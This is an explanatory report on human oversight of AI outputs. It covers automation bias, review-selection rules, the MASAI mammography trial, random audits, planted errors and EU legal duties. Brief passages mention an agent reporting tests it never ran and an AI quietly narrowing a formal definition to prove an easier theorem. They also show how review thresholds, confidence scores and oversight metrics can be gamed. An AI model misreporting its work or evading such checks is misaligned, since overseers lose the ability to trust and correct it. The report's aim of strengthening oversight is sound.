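An interface can show the AI's answer and prompt the reviewer to think about it before she approves it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking what assumption her approval rests on, or what evidence would change her mind.

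*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two such prompts on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. One prompt asked people to identify the plan's assumptions, and the other asked how the result would change if a key step were different. Some people got both prompts and some got neither. Three of the five tasks contained deliberate errors.

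People prompted to consider assumptions over-relied on the AI significantly less than people prompted to consider changed steps. But neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add one.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumptions prompt made people less accurate than no prompt. It ranked the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the earlier analysis and also reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round in one of the two. The prompt helped if the mistake is in the adjusted analysis, but otherwise it may have done harm. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived workload between the groups, so the prompts didn't seem to tire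 people.

Asking for a reason can also show how an AI influenced a decision. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* recorded why radiology residents changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly among the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who feels surer because the AI agrees with her may have no new evidence, unlike one who looks again and sees a lump.

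### Whether people will keep using these designs

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best reduced over-reliance. On average, the dislike was mild. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but were about as willing to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78). The trade-off is clearer in a correlation between attitudes and performance. People who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, though that could simply mean that trusting people follow an AI more readily.

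Users' opinions are a poor guide to which design works. In the writing experiment, people found the prompt about changed steps more helpful, but the group that used it had the highest rate of over-reliance. Extra effort doesn't always put people off. In the diagnostic trial, at least 95% of physicians in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. People may object more to effort that seems pointless. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants found checking every AI-graded test ineffective and frustrating.

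None of these experiments shows whether the benefits last. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the diagnostic and writing sessions about an hour. Over time, reviewers might learn to work around a design, for instance by entering a careless first answer to see the AI's. In the diagnostic trial, six physicians in the judge-first group (14%) departed from the instructions within an hour, with a researcher present, and no one outside that group did. Reviewers might also get used to reading the scan first. A hospital could find out by comparing the accuracy of first answers in the first month and the sixth.

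### Matching the design to the error

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, which resembles complacency, from strong automation bias, in which people follow the system despite knowing of contrary evidence. A design that makes the radiologist look at the scan can help with weak bias but does little for strong bias, because in that case she has already seen the bright patch.

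| Error | Why the reviewer might accept it | Design that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a bleed | Nothing draws her attention to it | Reading the scan before seeing the answer |
| The tool marks calcium as a bleed | She doesn't examine the marked spot | An explanation that shows her where to look |
| The tool dismisses a patch that she suspects is blood | She trusts the tool over herself | A recorded first judgement, with disagreements going to someone else |
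| The tool guesses at an unusual case | The guess looks like its other answers | A confidence display, if the tool is usually unsure when it is wrong |
| An agent reports a test that it never ran | The summary reads well | The raw log |
| An agent's plan rests on a false assumption | The plan seems coherent | A question about its assumptions |

These pairings follow from how each design works, but researchers haven't tested most of them directly. A reviewer also doesn't know which kind of error she will face, so an organisation has to choose a design for the errors that would do the most harm. For a tool that looks for brain haemorrhages, the most harmful error is probably a missed bleed. This favours having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the tool's result, although trials of judge-first review give only modest evidence that she would catch more.

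## Choosing what people review and testing whether they catch errors

The designs in the last section change how people review an output. An organisation can also choose which outputs people review, and it may get better results if most go unreviewed.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and AI do better together than apart. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

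When people did better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better than people, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). One team in the analysis found both patterns using the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
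| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In the hotel task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but more recent clinical evidence looks similar. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI helped clinicians, especially junior ones, but that the team rarely beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, is more positive, reporting that most of them found benefits for human-AI teams. Both findings can be true, because a team can do better than the clinician alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

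According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), an essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, having them correct its errors will probably make its results worse. Its authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of the four have financial interests in medical AI.

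Despite these averages, it may still be useful for a person to review some cases, because someone who is worse than the AI overall may be better on certain ones. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, however, people made the final decisions after input from the AI. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, and their results were slightly positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

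### Why reviewing a tenth can beat reviewing everything

Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer removes more errors than she adds, which can be true for some groups of outputs and not for others. Take the reviewer from the opening section, who catches half of all errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs. Suppose an AI marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain and gets 30 of those wrong. It is confident about the other 900 and gets 9 of them wrong.

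| What she reviews | Wrong results, uncertain group | Wrong results, confident group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Everything | 16.4 | 22.3 | 38.7 |
| Only the uncertain group | 16.4 | 9 | 25.4 |

Reviewing every output takes the reviewer ten times as long as reviewing only the 100 uncertain ones and achieves almost nothing overall, because she harms the confident outputs nearly as much as she improves the uncertain ones. If she reviewed only the uncertain outputs, she could also use some of the time saved to check them more carefully.

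The table treats a missed error and a false rejection as equally harmful. If a missed error is more than about four times as harmful as a false rejection, she should review the confident group too, provided she has time.

### Ways to choose

Selecting by the AI's confidence takes little extra work, since many systems already produce a score. But in the example, nobody checks the nine confident errors. This happens even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, so that outputs with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. A systematic fault can make the problem much worse. A tool that has learned to read some patterns of calcium as blood may give those patterns the same confidence scores as real bleeds. Since no one reviews the high-confidence outputs, they can appear free of errors for as long as the rule is in place. A supplier could also raise the scores so that fewer cases go to people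 and its product appears to need less oversight.

Selecting by stakes means reviewing the outputs that would do the most harm if wrong. Suppose a five-minute review catches half of all errors. An AI's draft emails are wrong 5% of the time, and each mistake takes an hour to fix, so a review saves 1.5 minutes on average, less time than it takes. Its database deletions are wrong only 0.5% of the time, but each mistake takes 100 hours to fix, so a review saves 15 minutes. The deletions are worth reviewing and the emails aren't, even though the emails are wrong ten times as often.

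Reversibility matters for the same reason. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, a programmer whose agent takes 40 actions an hour would review about one irreversible action every three hours, which is easily manageable. But reviewing only irreversible actions misses harm that builds up over many small steps. The rule is also easy to evade, such as by splitting one large payment into ten that each fall below the limit for review.

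Selecting by unfamiliarity means sending a person the cases that look unlike those the developer used to train or test the system. This can catch some confident errors, such as a wrong reading of a child's scan by a tool trained on adults. It misses familiar kinds of cases that the tool has always got wrong. The results also depend on how the software measures similarity, because it can rate two scans as similar when they differ in the detail that matters.

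All of these rules can still send a reviewer more than she can handle. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite figures that the average security team gets 4,484 alerts a day and can't act on two-thirds of them. They propose choosing which alerts to show by the reviewer's spare capacity as well as by risk. Their example is a submarine technician who watches for cyberattacks alongside other duties. Software would estimate how busy the crew was from the boat's depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres, then hold back low-value alerts at busy times.

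Holding back alerts could teach the technician to assume that nothing is wrong when she sees no alert. The proposal is therefore to keep every hidden alert for later audit and have her regularly review a sample. Conklin and colleagues haven't tested whether their estimates predict how well people review.

### The MASAI trial

The most thorough test of a selection rule in real use comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read the images.

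The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists read the images before turning the marks on. They had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.

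*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers each procedure found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of following the women for at least two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that appear after a screening that didn't detect them. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

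| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. At 50 readings an hour, that saves about 970 hours.

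The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the saved work, and the trial rules out an increase that large.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. If most of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers would probably have fallen much more. Many of the extra cancers were probably slower-growing ones that a later screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade. But low-grade in situ cancers, which are particularly likely to be harmless, did not increase.

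The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing who gets a second reading from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. Fewer readings should by themselves lower detection, so the extra cancers presumably came from the scores and marks. Their influence on radiologists was partly deliberate. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they wanted the scores to lower radiologists' threshold for a recall when cancer is likely and raise it when cancer is unlikely.

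Lång and colleagues also reported where the cancers were among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of examinations that got two readers contained 85% of the cancers found. But the table leaves out cancers that both the software and the single radiologist missed, which are the errors this rule would fail to catch. Norwegian data on the same version of the software suggest that there are some. According to AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers*, 39.4% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening, so about 60% had scored lower and would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule. Not all of these were mistakes, since some cancers wouldn't have been visible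 yet. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

A different design protects against cancers that the AI confidently misses. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a version of another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could then send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A low score did not reduce human review, because both radiologists had already read the mammogram. This design found more cancers than double reading alone, but it does not reduce the radiologists' reading workload.

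MASAI took place at a single reading centre, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely on the software too much over time. The 20 months of recruitment may have been too short to reveal this. A later version of the software could also distribute its scores differently.

### What random checks can find

In the MASAI trial, one radiologist still read each of the scans that the software scored lowest. At 50 readings an hour, finding each cancer among scans scored 1 to 7 took about 100 hours, so a hospital might be tempted to stop reading them. It would then need another way to notice if the software started giving low scores to the wrong scans.

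A random sample can reveal faults that nobody expected. If a fault affects a share p of outputs, the chance that n random checks include at least one faulty output is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a fault affecting 1% of outputs, 300 checks include at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the reviewer also has to recognise it. If her detection rate h is 0.5, the chance that she catches at least one is

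1 − (1 − ph)ⁿ = 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰,

or about 78%. She would need about 600 checks to reach 95%.

Having a second person reread the same 300 outputs would help less than checking 300 new ones. If the two readers' misses are independent, together they catch 75% of faulty outputs, and the chance of revealing the fault rises to about 90%, compared with 95% for checking 300 new outputs. A second reading does help weed out false alarms, though. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs, her 300 checks produce about six false rejections and only one or two real catches.

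Missed errors also make a clean sample weaker evidence. If a reviewer who misses half of all errors finds none in 300 outputs, she can rule out error rates above about 2%. If she caught every error, she could rule out rates above about 1%. Random checks quickly become impractical as faults get rarer. Even a reviewer who misses nothing would have to check about 15,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding one case of a fault that occurs once in 5,000.

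The speed of checking also matters. At 10 checks a day, 300 checks take a month. If the system produces 1,000 outputs a day and 1% are faulty, about 300 faulty outputs will have gone out by then. An organisation could run more checks just after an update, when new faults are most likely.

Random checks are harder to game than the other rules if nobody knows in advance which outputs the reviewer will check. If a department chooses its own sample, or has a day's warning, it can tidy up those cases first. The sample should also include outputs that other rules have exempted from review, because these include errors the AI made with high confidence.

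### Planting errors

An organisation can estimate how often the AI is wrong by checking its outputs at random. To find out how often the reviewer notices errors, the organisation needs errors it already knows about.

Airports plant fake threats to test whether baggage screeners catch them. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener finds out afterwards whether she caught it, and the airport can calculate her detection rate during ordinary shifts. It could hardly calculate that rate from real bombs, because they are extremely rare and nobody knows how many get through.

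Planting errors can also improve detection. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets reduced the low-prevalence effect in laboratory searches. Signal detection theory suggests that planting works by making reviewers more willing to reject outputs. The ideal reviewer from the section on attention catches only 10% of errors when 1% of outputs are wrong and a miss is as harmful as a false rejection. If planted errors replace 5% of the outputs she reviews and she treats them like real ones, about 6% of what she sees is wrong. Her best threshold for rejecting an output falls, so she catches 35% of errors but also rejects 0.9% of correct outputs, up from 0.05%. She is no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, so planting helps only if misses are worse than false rejections, as they are in airport screening. The detection rate measured with planted errors may fall once the planting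 stops.

The test works only if planted errors resemble real ones. A pasted gun might have an unnaturally sharp outline, and a screener who has seen the same picture before may recognise it without searching. Errors planted in an AI's work can also be recognisable as fakes. One way to check is to show reviewers a mixture of planted and natural errors and ask which are which. If they can tell, their score on the planted errors probably overstates how well they catch natural ones. Even if the planted errors are realistic, the test measures detection only of the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

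Estimating a single reviewer's detection rate precisely requires many planted errors. If she catches half of them, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 errors and 10 points with 100. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, one of them with a planted error, would need 100 working days to see 100 planted errors. At five minutes each, those 100 scans would take her a little over eight hours. Using 100 natural errors instead would take more than 800 hours, because at an error rate of 1% someone would have to reread about 10,000 scans to find them.

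Planted errors can also do damage. The airport's fake gun exists only on a screen, but a false report planted in a real patient's record could reach the staff treating that patient. A hospital can avoid this by inventing patients, though reviewers may recognise these more easily as tests. A software company must remove every planted defect that its reviewers miss.

The test should also measure false rejections, because we can't tell from the detection rate alone whether review improves accuracy. The experts in *EduPanel*, for example, disputed 44% of planted errors but also 10% of correct outputs. If they had rejected everything they disputed and corrected every real error among them, their review would have raised accuracy only for an AI that was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

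Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching planted errors. This would make it more tempting to cheat, for instance by warning other reviewers about the planted cases.

### Override rates and review times

Many organisations already record how often reviewers overrule the AI. This override rate, ph + (1 − p)f, is a poor measure of how well they review because it adds correct and mistaken rejections together. These three hypothetical reviewers have the same override rate.

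| Reviewer | Error rate (p) | Detection rate (h) | False-rejection rate (f) | Override rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% | +3.2 points |
| Rejects at random | 10% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | −5.4 points |
| Too suspicious of a good AI | 1% | 50% | 6.4% | 6.8% | −5.8 points |

In Lång and colleagues' analysis of the MASAI trial, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall all but obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 189 of these women, overruling 61% of the software's strongest warnings. They were clearly not choosing at random, because 136 of the 189 women had cancer. Whether they were right to dismiss the other 301 depends on how many of those women had cancer, which the override rate doesn't measure.

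A change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate falls by half, the AI may have improved, the reviewers may have stopped checking, or the mix of cases may have changed. Planted errors or a random audit can help show which.

Review times are informative mainly when they are impossibly short, such as five seconds for a 20-page log. Otherwise, a short time may reflect either skill or neglect. Lång and colleagues assume a rate of 50 mammograms an hour, or 72 seconds each, which might look careless to a manager who didn't know the work. A normal time doesn't guarantee attention either, as Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment showed.

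A second reviewer can provide a better estimate of how many errors were missed. Suppose Anna and Ben check the same outputs separately. Anna finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Ben caught 20 of Anna's 40, so his detection rate is about 50%. If his 30 errors are half of the total, there are about 60. Together they found 50, so about 10 remain. This assumes that their misses are independent. If both saw the AI's answer first, they would tend to miss the same errors, and more than 10 would remain.

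Later outcomes are the most convincing measure because they show which errors the reviewer missed. But they can take years to collect, as interval cancer counts did in MASAI.

| Measure | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Kinds of error that nobody planted | Learn to recognise the planted ones |
| Override rate | Whether the overrides were right | Change trivial details |
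| Review time | Whether she was paying attention | Leave the file open |
| Second reviewer | Errors that both people miss | Let the second person see the first verdict |
| Later outcomes | Harm that nobody traces back to the AI | Stop recording or looking for failures |

### Checks that need no judgement

Some properties of an output don't need a human reviewer at all. A program can check that an invoice adds up, that a report has the right patient's number on it, that a cited document exists, or that an agent really ran the tests it says it ran. Such a check applies the same rule to every output and doesn't get tired. (Automated screening of an agent's actions is different, because the classifier has to judge what the user would allow.)

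In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every logical step, so mathematicians don't have to search those proofs for gaps. OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so human reviewers have the clearest reason to check those.

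A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. If a definition is slightly too narrow, an AI could prove an easier theorem than the intended one, and the software would accept the proof because it is valid for the statement as written. A definition narrowed deliberately to make the proof easier would look much the same as a mistake. The reviewer needs to know the field, but reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

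Machine checks also leave fewer errors for the reviewer to find. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 100 outputs and a program catches 6 of them, leaving 94 outputs with 4 errors, a rate of about 4.3%. The reviewer in the opening example raises accuracy only when the error rate is above 3.8%, so reviewing these outputs would help only slightly. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot, because the program has removed the ones that a simple rule could identify. If her detection rate falls from 50% to 40%, the threshold rises to about 4.8%, and reviewing all 94 outputs would lower accuracy. She would do better to review only those where an error is likely or would be especially costly.

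## The overseer's authority, working conditions and legal duties

A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

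Targets can keep employees from properly checking a system's output, much as a ban would. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared the income that welfare recipients reported with their tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees had to validate the notices, but their targets rewarded the number issued over accuracy, and many processed them without proper review.

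Reviewers may also stay silent to protect themselves, because overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right can have consequences for them. Suppose following a wrong recommendation brings a reviewer 1 unit of blame, since everyone trusted the system, and overriding a right one brings her 9. She minimises her expected blame by overriding only when she is more than 90% sure the system is wrong. If she suspects 50 real errors in a month but is that sure about only 10, she stops 10. Anyone who looked only at the final decisions would conclude she had failed to notice the other 40.

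### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table shows how these conditions apply to the Polish advisers.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | The Polish advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the system or its effects | They could override the algorithm, but where managers banned this the option existed only on paper |
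| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it | They had little training, and the results were hard to assess |
| Self-control | The ability to choose that action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Heavy caseloads left little time to think about each person |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Their managers gave them a reason to put compliance ahead of the job seeker |

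How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its assessments. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a stop button that doesn't work.

The Robodebt employees failed to meet a different condition. As the EDPS interprets the case, they had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory, but their targets gave them the wrong intentions. The EDPS also describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

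Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions in the table is morally responsible for the outcome. Overseers seem to connect these conditions with responsibility too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one.

The conditions are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. "Enough knowledge" means enough to recognise the risk, so a reviewer who misses an error lacks it almost by definition. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment were free to reject the AI's recommendations and presumably wanted to be right, and an assessor using a checklist beforehand could easily have judged that they had enough knowledge too.

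### Oversight as a job

An overseer with full authority still has to keep doing the work for months. In 2025 workshops by Faas and colleagues, twelve people from computer science and psychology, all with grading experience, worked in groups of three to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they didn't have time to do. Some felt useless, bored or tired.

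The participants' feelings also affected what they wanted to check. One focused on tests with full marks, which seemed most efficient, but felt bad because every correction took points from a student. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and found this more pleasant. If overseers generally prefer the pleasant corrections, errors in students' favour will tend to go uncorrected.

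Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues and with the AI. Two groups designed interfaces with only a button to finish the whole task and no accept-or-reject choice for each test. This could discourage people from regrading everything, but it also leaves no record of which tests anyone approved.

In a longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI as part of their jobs. For three months, they accompanied the tutors on a university statistics course that had an AI learning assistant for its 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and twelve weeks,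 and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the task repetitive, felt cut off from the students, and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Their doubts had some basis, because the researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once, in week nine.

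In the same week, the researchers added new features to the interface. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other, but they still doubted whether the work mattered. Although they praised the sharing page in discussion, seven of the eight rated the task in the questionnaires as no more sociable than before.

The tutors also gave contradictory feedback because nobody had told them exactly how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone with authority over the system has to choose the standard, because an interface can only display it. Without a standard, nobody can calculate the tutors' detection rate.

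The study involved eight people on one course, who used the new interface for only about three weeks. It shows that oversight can be unsatisfying work even when the workload is light. It didn't measure how many errors the participants caught, so any effect on detection is an inference.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the radiologist, the provider is the company that sells the AI tool and the deployer is her hospital.

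Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do;
- remain alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover causal power and knowledge fairly well, but they don't mention caseloads or performance targets. An overseer working under targets like Robodebt's would therefore have to argue that the law's "necessary support" includes enough time and freedom to disagree.

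These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real, and that even they may not.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare an overseer in the loop to a gate and an overseer on the loop to a switch. When an overseer in the loop is absent, nothing happens until she returns, whereas every output takes effect when an overseer on the loop is absent. Baum and Laux interpret Article 14 as requiring an overseer on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene. A radiologist who has to sign every report is in the loop, but she meets that standard only if she can also recognise and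 change a wrong report.

The requirements are harder to apply to AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. A programmer using four coding agents may be able to stop any of them but not know when to do so.

Several papers turn the Act into checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that a human operator can take control at any time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions about who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it happens, and how overseers learn of anomalies. These checks would reveal an override that doesn't work or an untrained overseer. An organisation would still need other measures, such as planted errors, to find out whether the overseer catches errors.

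### Who has to counter automation bias

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions one. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of this bias. But the provider controls only some of its causes, such as the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and what happens to people who disagree with the system. For example, a warning on the Polish advisers' screens would not have lifted their managers' ban.

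Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Articles 14 and 26 together and argue that deployers must also counter the bias where they control its causes. They call this interpretation plausible, but the Act doesn't state it outright.

They also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They think a notice isn't enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Providers might also overcorrect by encouraging overseers to doubt every output. The provider would look compliant, but more false rejections would harm the deployer and the people whose cases are at stake.

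It is hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake. In the earlier anchoring example, a radiologist missed 10 of the tool's 100 errors when she judged alone and 50 when she saw its answers first. If she would have missed those 10 either way, seeing the answers first caused 40 of the 50 misses, so it probably caused any given one. But a court could reach this conclusion only if someone had measured her performance under both conditions, and hospitals rarely have such data.

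Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert testimony about working conditions. An expert could examine what the overseers knew about automation bias and look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of their decisions. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement experimentally might be the gold standard, but that lawmakers are unlikely to demand it because of the cost. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

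For some decisions, people also disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that its provider considers fair if women are selected at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If ten women and ten men apply and the system invites three women and four men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the result fails the provider's test. Inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably accept the result. The provider's threshold also doesn't determine whether the result is lawful.

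A provider can also avoid Article 14 by assessing its own system as not high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias can make such a system more influential than the provider intended, but the duty to counter that bias applies only to high-risk systems.

### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

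Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision.

The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the ruling means that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even if a person can decide otherwise. A bank could therefore train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and give them authority to override the score, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. The officers would be able to intervene, which is Article 14's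 concern, but the SCHUFA test depends on what the decision actually rests on.

The EDPS's 2025 guidance takes a similar approach, although it doesn't offer a legal interpretation. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it acted alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and to set up oversight accordingly. It recommends outside audits of how far overseers depend on the system, and training that includes cases in which the system failed. It also says that overseers must be able to override the system without fearing for their position.

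The EDPS cites VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, as an example of what an audit can reveal. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but like any override rate, this doesn't show how often they were right to follow them.

### Does requiring oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). According to Sterz and colleagues, he argues that there is little evidence that people can reliably oversee these algorithms, and that requiring oversight may mainly serve to make imperfect systems acceptable. For example, a welfare office can answer objections to a faulty algorithm by saying that an employee checks every result, even if she can't catch the faults.

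Green proposes requiring institutions to have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on human oversight to justify it. This seems right for systems whose errors people can measure. Robodebt would have struggled to meet this requirement, since a trial with known errors could have shown whether employees with those targets stopped wrong notices. The proposal is harder to apply where people disagree about what counts as an error, as in the hiring example.

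### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator is the most visible person when something goes wrong, even if others designed the system, set the hours and wrote the procedures.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that her distraction kept her from acting in time. It also found that Uber's system didn't do enough to ensure she was paying attention.

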